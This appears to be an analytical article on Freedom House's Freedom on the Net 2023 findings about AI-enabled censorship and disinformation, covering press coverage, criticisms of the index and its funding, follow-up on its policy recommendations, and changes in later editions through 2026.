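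These examples show that Chinese chatbots censored political subjects in 2023, but not how often they did so. Freedom on the Net 2023 doesn't give the number of questions asked, a refusal rate or a comparison with foreign chatbots, which also refuse some requests. To measure this censorship, researchers would need to ask Chinese and foreign models the same political questions, in Chinese and in English, and count refusals separately from false or incomplete answers. They would also need to test each model outside its app, because a company can filter the app's answers without changing the model.

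The evidence from other countries is weaker. In a follow-up article, Freedom House grouped Russia and Vietnam with China as countries where the authorities had moved to make chatbots reinforce censorship. The original essay reports that Vietnamese officials warned citizens against ChatGPT and accused it of smearing the Communist Party. It also reports that Yandex, Sistemma and other Russian companies launched their own chatbots. A warning does not prevent people from using ChatGPT, and the launch of these chatbots does not show that the Russian state controls their answers.

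### Older methods of censorship

Cruder methods remained common throughout the coverage period. Freedom House counted 45 countries that forced the removal of content, 41 that blocked websites with political, social or religious material, and 22 that blocked social media platforms. Nineteen countries blocked virtual private networks, which people use to get around censorship, and 16 restricted internet connectivity.

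Two of these totals happen to match the AI figures but count different things. Social media was blocked in 22 countries, and 22 pushed platforms towards automated moderation. Governments restricted connectivity in 16 countries, and people used generative AI to distort information in 16.

Governments sometimes use blocking to enforce removal rules. In July and August 2022, Indonesia restricted Yahoo, PayPal, the gaming platform Steam and several other sites until they complied with a regulation that demands quick removal of broad categories of speech. After that, any platform in Indonesia had a strong reason to automate removals. In the first half of 2026, Meta restricted 20.6 million items there, more than in any other country, although the total does not show how many of these restrictions the regulation caused.

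Blunt methods such as cutting or restricting internet access also work when filters cannot keep up. During China's protests of November 2022, people used coded phrases and posted so much that the censors fell behind, though Vesteinsson told Hendrix that the censors later caught up. In Iran, mass protest overwhelmed an advanced censorship system, and the authorities cut internet connections instead. Sudan's authorities restricted the internet in April 2023, when heavy fighting had trapped hundreds of thousands of people who needed it to communicate.

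## How the findings were received and followed up

Soon after publication, four news outlets reported both of the report's AI counts. Time (2023) quoted the 16-country finding word for word. The news outlet Context stayed close to Freedom House's wording and repeated its warning that 16 was probably an undercount. Gizmodo attributed the use of AI to "political leaders" and mentioned only deepfakes, although the count also covers AI-written text.

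The shift towards governments is subtler in a Washington Post editorial, *What artificial intelligence means for internet freedom* (2023). The editorial board wrote that "states are seizing on these burgeoning capabilities" and gave the 16-country figure in the same sentence, so a reader would naturally take it as a count of governments. The first of its two examples was Venezuelan state media, but the other was Team Jorge, a private Israeli firm.

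| Outlet | The 16 countries | The 22 countries | Older methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Freedom House's own words | Laws require platforms to remove certain content | AI has not replaced traditional repression |
| Gizmodo | Political leaders used deepfakes | Laws mandate the use of AI | Most manipulation still relied on bots and paid trolls |
| Context | Use in 16 countries, probably an undercount | Companies had to use automated systems | Not discussed |
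| The Washington Post | Use in 16 countries, introduced as something states do | Companies had to use automated systems | Much of the decline involved established technologies |

The report counted 22 countries whose governments pushed companies towards automated content removal, in some cases only indirectly. Gizmodo, Context and The Washington Post overstated this finding, as the press release had, by not mentioning that some of the pressure was indirect. Time wrote only that laws in 22 countries require platforms to remove certain content, and did not mention automation.

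The Washington Post's explanation of the decline came closest to what the country scores show. Its editorial board wrote that much of the year's deterioration involved "more established technologies" and that AI mostly made old types of repression easier. Time opened by blaming the decline partly on AI, but then quoted Allie Funk, the essay's lead author, who named the wider decline of democracy and China's success in exporting its model of internet control as the two main drivers over the past decade. Her omission of AI is notable, even though she was speaking about ten years rather than one.

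### Criticisms of the index and its funding

Freedom on the Net depends on expert judgement, and political scientists disagree about how far to trust such ratings. Their debate is about expert-coded indices in general, not Freedom on the Net. The current debate began with *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, in which Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared expert ratings of democracy with indicators that need less judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections. They found little sign of a global decline in those indicators. One possible explanation is that the experts had grown more pessimistic. Researchers from V-Dem, a large expert-coded democracy dataset, replied that such indicators miss many of the ways elected leaders weaken democracy. They also saw little evidence that their coders were growing more pessimistic.

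Freedom House's own country counts allow a rough version of the same comparison. People faced arrest or other legal penalties for online expression in 55 of 70 countries in the 2023 edition, 56 of 72 in 2024 and 57 of 72 in 2025. Freedom House called the 2023 and 2025 totals records, but the share of countries stayed at 78 or 79 percent throughout. Governments blocked websites in at least 41 countries in both the 2023 and 2024 editions, though the 2024 edition covered two more countries. In all three editions, more countries' scores fell than rose.

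This looks a little like the pattern Little and Meng described, but it is weak evidence of bias because country counts ignore severity. Kenya's seven-hour internet shutdown in 2024 and Iran's 88-day shutdown in 2026 would each add one country to the count, whereas the scores are meant to reflect how severe a restriction was.

A more specific criticism is that neither of the two headline AI counts covers surveillance, which may be the most established repressive use of AI. Freedom House acknowledged in its interview with Hendrix that AI had worsened digital repression for many years, especially through surveillance, and that the 2023 report did not focus on this. That was a reasonable limit for an essay prompted by new chatbots and image generators.

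Freedom House's funding also raises a concern about donor influence. Its *Acknowledgements* (2024) lists the donors to that year's edition, including Google, Verizon, the Dutch foreign ministry and the US State Department. On the same page, Freedom House says it "is committed to editorial independence" and is solely responsible for the content.

Freedom House's publications are a better test of its independence than a declaration like this, which can't prove it. In the 2023 essay, Funk and colleagues criticised Google by name for cutting staff who worked on issues such as elections and content moderation. They also opposed an American ban on TikTok and argued that technology companies could not be left to regulate themselves. But they recommended that internet companies keep most of their legal protection for what users post, which suits Google very well. Many digital rights groups hold the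 same view for their own reasons, so this agreement with Google's interests doesn't show that Google bought the recommendation.

The American score is harder to interpret. The United States lost three points in the 2025 edition, the first that Freedom House published after Washington cut its funding. Vesteinsson and Baker attributed the decline to specific events, including the detention of foreign nationals for nonviolent online expression and politicised investigations of media and technology companies. A sceptic could see retaliation in the timing, or could argue that the earlier scores had been too generous to a donor, but readers can check the events themselves.

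Some readers will object to the essay's treatment of catastrophic risk. Funk and colleagues wrote that debates about existential risks from future AI "should not be allowed to overshadow" the damage to internet freedom today. This warning is sensible if it means legislators shouldn't put off dealing with censorship while they debate superintelligence, but it would be a poor reason to neglect the larger risk. A harm that has not happened yet may need work well in advance, particularly if nobody could reverse it. Some remedies would help with both problems, including independent audits, disclosure about how companies train and test their models, and regulators with technical staff. The two problems compete to some extent for legislators' limited time, but the essay contains no evidence that concern about existential risk had displaced work on censorship or disinformation.

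### What became of the recommendations

In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Funk and colleagues considered this a starting point and wanted binding law based on human rights. They recommended independent audits, human rights impact assessments and a human alternative to automated decisions such as the removal of a post. They also wanted companies to label AI-generated content with a cryptographic signature, which would let software check a file's origin. Propagandists can avoid the signature by using tools that don't add one.

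The European Union came closest to doing what Freedom House recommended. Freedom House wanted the EU's AI Act, then under negotiation, to at least require labels on AI-generated media and impact assessments for uses that threaten fundamental rights. The final act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires both. Providers of generative AI must mark their output in a machine-readable form, and those who publish deepfakes must disclose them, with lighter duties for art and satire. The duty to assess effects on fundamental rights is narrower than Freedom House wanted, because it falls mainly on public bodies and private providers of public services that use high-risk systems. It generally does not apply to a social media company's moderation software. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers moderation on large platforms.

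In the United States, the recommendations had less lasting success:

- **Executive order.** Freedom House urged the White House to complete an order that it was already drafting. President Biden signed one on 30 October 2023, less than four weeks after the report came out. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
- **Campaign advertising.** Freedom House wanted the Federal Election Commission to ban AI-generated images that deliberately misrepresent candidates. In September 2024 the commission declined to write a new rule and said that its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied to AI as well. That ban is mainly about people who falsely claim to act for a rival candidate or party, so it might not cover something like the DeSantis campaign's fake pictures of Trump and Fauci.
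- **Legislation.** Congress has not passed the general, rights-based AI law that Freedom House called for. It did pass the narrower TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in 2025 and which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Freedom House called this an important step, but also reported civil society groups' concern that the act's removal procedure lacks safeguards against false reports.

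Freedom House probably deserves little credit for the successes. The EU had been working on its act since 2021, and the executive order was under way before the report appeared.

### AI in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions

The main essay of the next edition, *The Struggle for Trust Online* (Funk, Vesteinsson and Baker, 2024), focused on elections. It reported that internet freedom had declined for a fourteenth year and that China and Myanmar were now tied as the worst environments. Some of its AI examples showed opposition movements using the technology to get around repression. Imran Khan's party in Pakistan used an AI avatar to deliver speeches he had written in prison. The Belarusian opposition created an AI-generated candidate, Yas Gaspadar, who could speak freely without risk of arrest.

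A new count of countries would have needed a clearer definition, as these examples show. Khan's avatar influenced public debate, so it would meet the loose version of the 2023 finding. If the audience knew what it was watching, the avatar would not meet the stricter version, which required someone to distort information. According to The Record (2024), many campaigns used generative AI during that edition's coverage period, and only some of these uses spread false information. As campaign use of generative AI becomes routine, a count that includes every use will rise quickly but be a poor measure of deception.

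In the 2025 edition, Vesteinsson and Baker wrote about "AI sovereignty", the idea that a government should keep significant control over the AI systems, data and computing infrastructure its country uses. They were concerned that a state-backed model could have censorship built in from the start. Thailand, which heavily censors criticism of its monarchy, had released a model trained to understand "Thai context and culture". Russia and Belarus had announced plans for AI based on "fundamental and traditional values". In Iran, a senior scientist said the national AI platform was designed to work even if the country lost its connection to the global internet.

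Vesteinsson and Baker were mostly warning about the future. They wrote that such projects "could" strengthen censorship or "may" help surveillance, and did not report tests of how the Thai or Iranian systems answered political questions. Their concern is still a natural extension of the 2023 findings on Chinese chatbots. A government that funds a model, hosts it and has a say in its training data has more ways to shape its answers than one that can only order a foreign company to remove posts.

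By October 2026, Freedom House was also worried about the laws governments had written to control AI. It supported several narrow measures, such as Britain's decision to extend its law on nonconsensual intimate imagery to AI tools, but warned that officials had abused some of the new laws to restrict speech.

Its clearest example comes from the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí, which made it a crime to use AI to imitate a person's face or voice without permission, or to deliberately spread AI-generated disinformation. Although the law has an exception for journalism, the authorities used it in May 2026 to arrest two online journalists, apparently for reporting on a video in which a local gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated.

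The law in San Luis Potosí extends the liar's dividend. In 2023 Palanivel Thiagarajan could only deny that the recordings of him were real, but once the governor of San Luis Potosí had called the video a fake, the law gave the authorities a reason to arrest people who reported on it. This is a danger whether or not the governor was right, because journalists often need to report on a video before anyone knows if it is genuine.

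India's 2026 rules are similarly awkward for Freedom House. It had recommended labels for AI-generated content in 2023, and India introduced them in the same package that cut the deadline for removing posts to three hours. Freedom House still considers labelling a positive step, and its recommendation did not cause the shorter deadline. But its 2023 recommendations on AI focused more on what a good law should contain than on how a hostile government might use one.

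Freedom on the Net 2023 counted the countries with AI-generated disinformation and those with laws that push platforms to automate. Freedom House did not publish a comparable update of either count in its 2025 or 2026 essays, and neither count appears in the key findings for 2024. The 2024 edition does count countries with progovernment commentators, but it covers only countries with elections and includes commentators who do not use AI. Freedom on the Net therefore does not show whether either of the 2023 counts has since risen.

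### Fewer countries and fewer outside researchers

| Edition | Countries covered | Share of the world's internet users | Countries that worsened | Countries that improved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 70 | 88% | 29 | 20 |
| 2024 | 72 | 87% | 27 | 18 |
| 2025 | 72 | 89% | 28 | 17 |
| 2026 | 38 | about 71% | 16 | 8 |

The 2026 edition reports a sixteenth consecutive year of decline in internet freedom, but it covers far fewer countries. Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 countries and kept 38, chosen to represent different regions, kinds of government and forms of internet control. *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet* (Hendrix, 2026) records the share of internet users covered, which Kian Vesteinsson gave at the launch event. That share fell much less than the number of countries because the 38 include very populous ones such as China, India and the United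 States.

In its note on the pause, Freedom House gave no reason but asked readers for donations. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, connect the changes to the Trump administration's funding cuts. The American government had funded a substantial part of Freedom on the Net for years. In 2026, Freedom House staff wrote the country summaries and consulted independent experts on only some countries.

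The change in method began a year earlier. According to Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year*, Freedom House had to end its longstanding contracts with researchers and redesign the project after it lost its American funding. More than 95 outside researchers had worked on the 2024 edition. The 2025 edition still covered 72 countries, so the country total does not reflect this change.

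Losing researchers could bias the scores in either direction. Local experts notice court cases, informal pressure and self-censorship that never reach the international press, so without them staff may miss a decline. Staff may also miss small improvements, which tend to get less news coverage than crackdowns. They can confirm large events without local experts, such as Iran cutting most of its population off from the internet for about 88 days. A change of one or two points in a country that rarely makes international news deserves more caution.

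The smaller sample doesn't by itself create a decline, because Freedom House compares each country with its own score from the year before. Among the 38 countries, eight more worsened than improved. For the full group of 72 to show more improvements than declines, improvements would have to outnumber declines by at least nine in the 34 missing countries. That seems unlikely given the 2025 results, in which declines outnumbered improvements by 11, but it is possible.

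Totals and percentages are less safe to compare. Freedom House found AI-generated disinformation in 16 countries in the 2023 edition, which was 23 percent of the countries covered. The same number would be 42 percent of the countries in the 2026 edition. A fair comparison would use only the countries that appear in both. The same problem affects a figure that Hendrix and Jahangir cite from the 2026 edition, that only 9.1 percent of the world's internet users live in countries rated Free. That percentage falls whenever Freedom House stops covering a Free country, even if nothing has changed for the people who live there.
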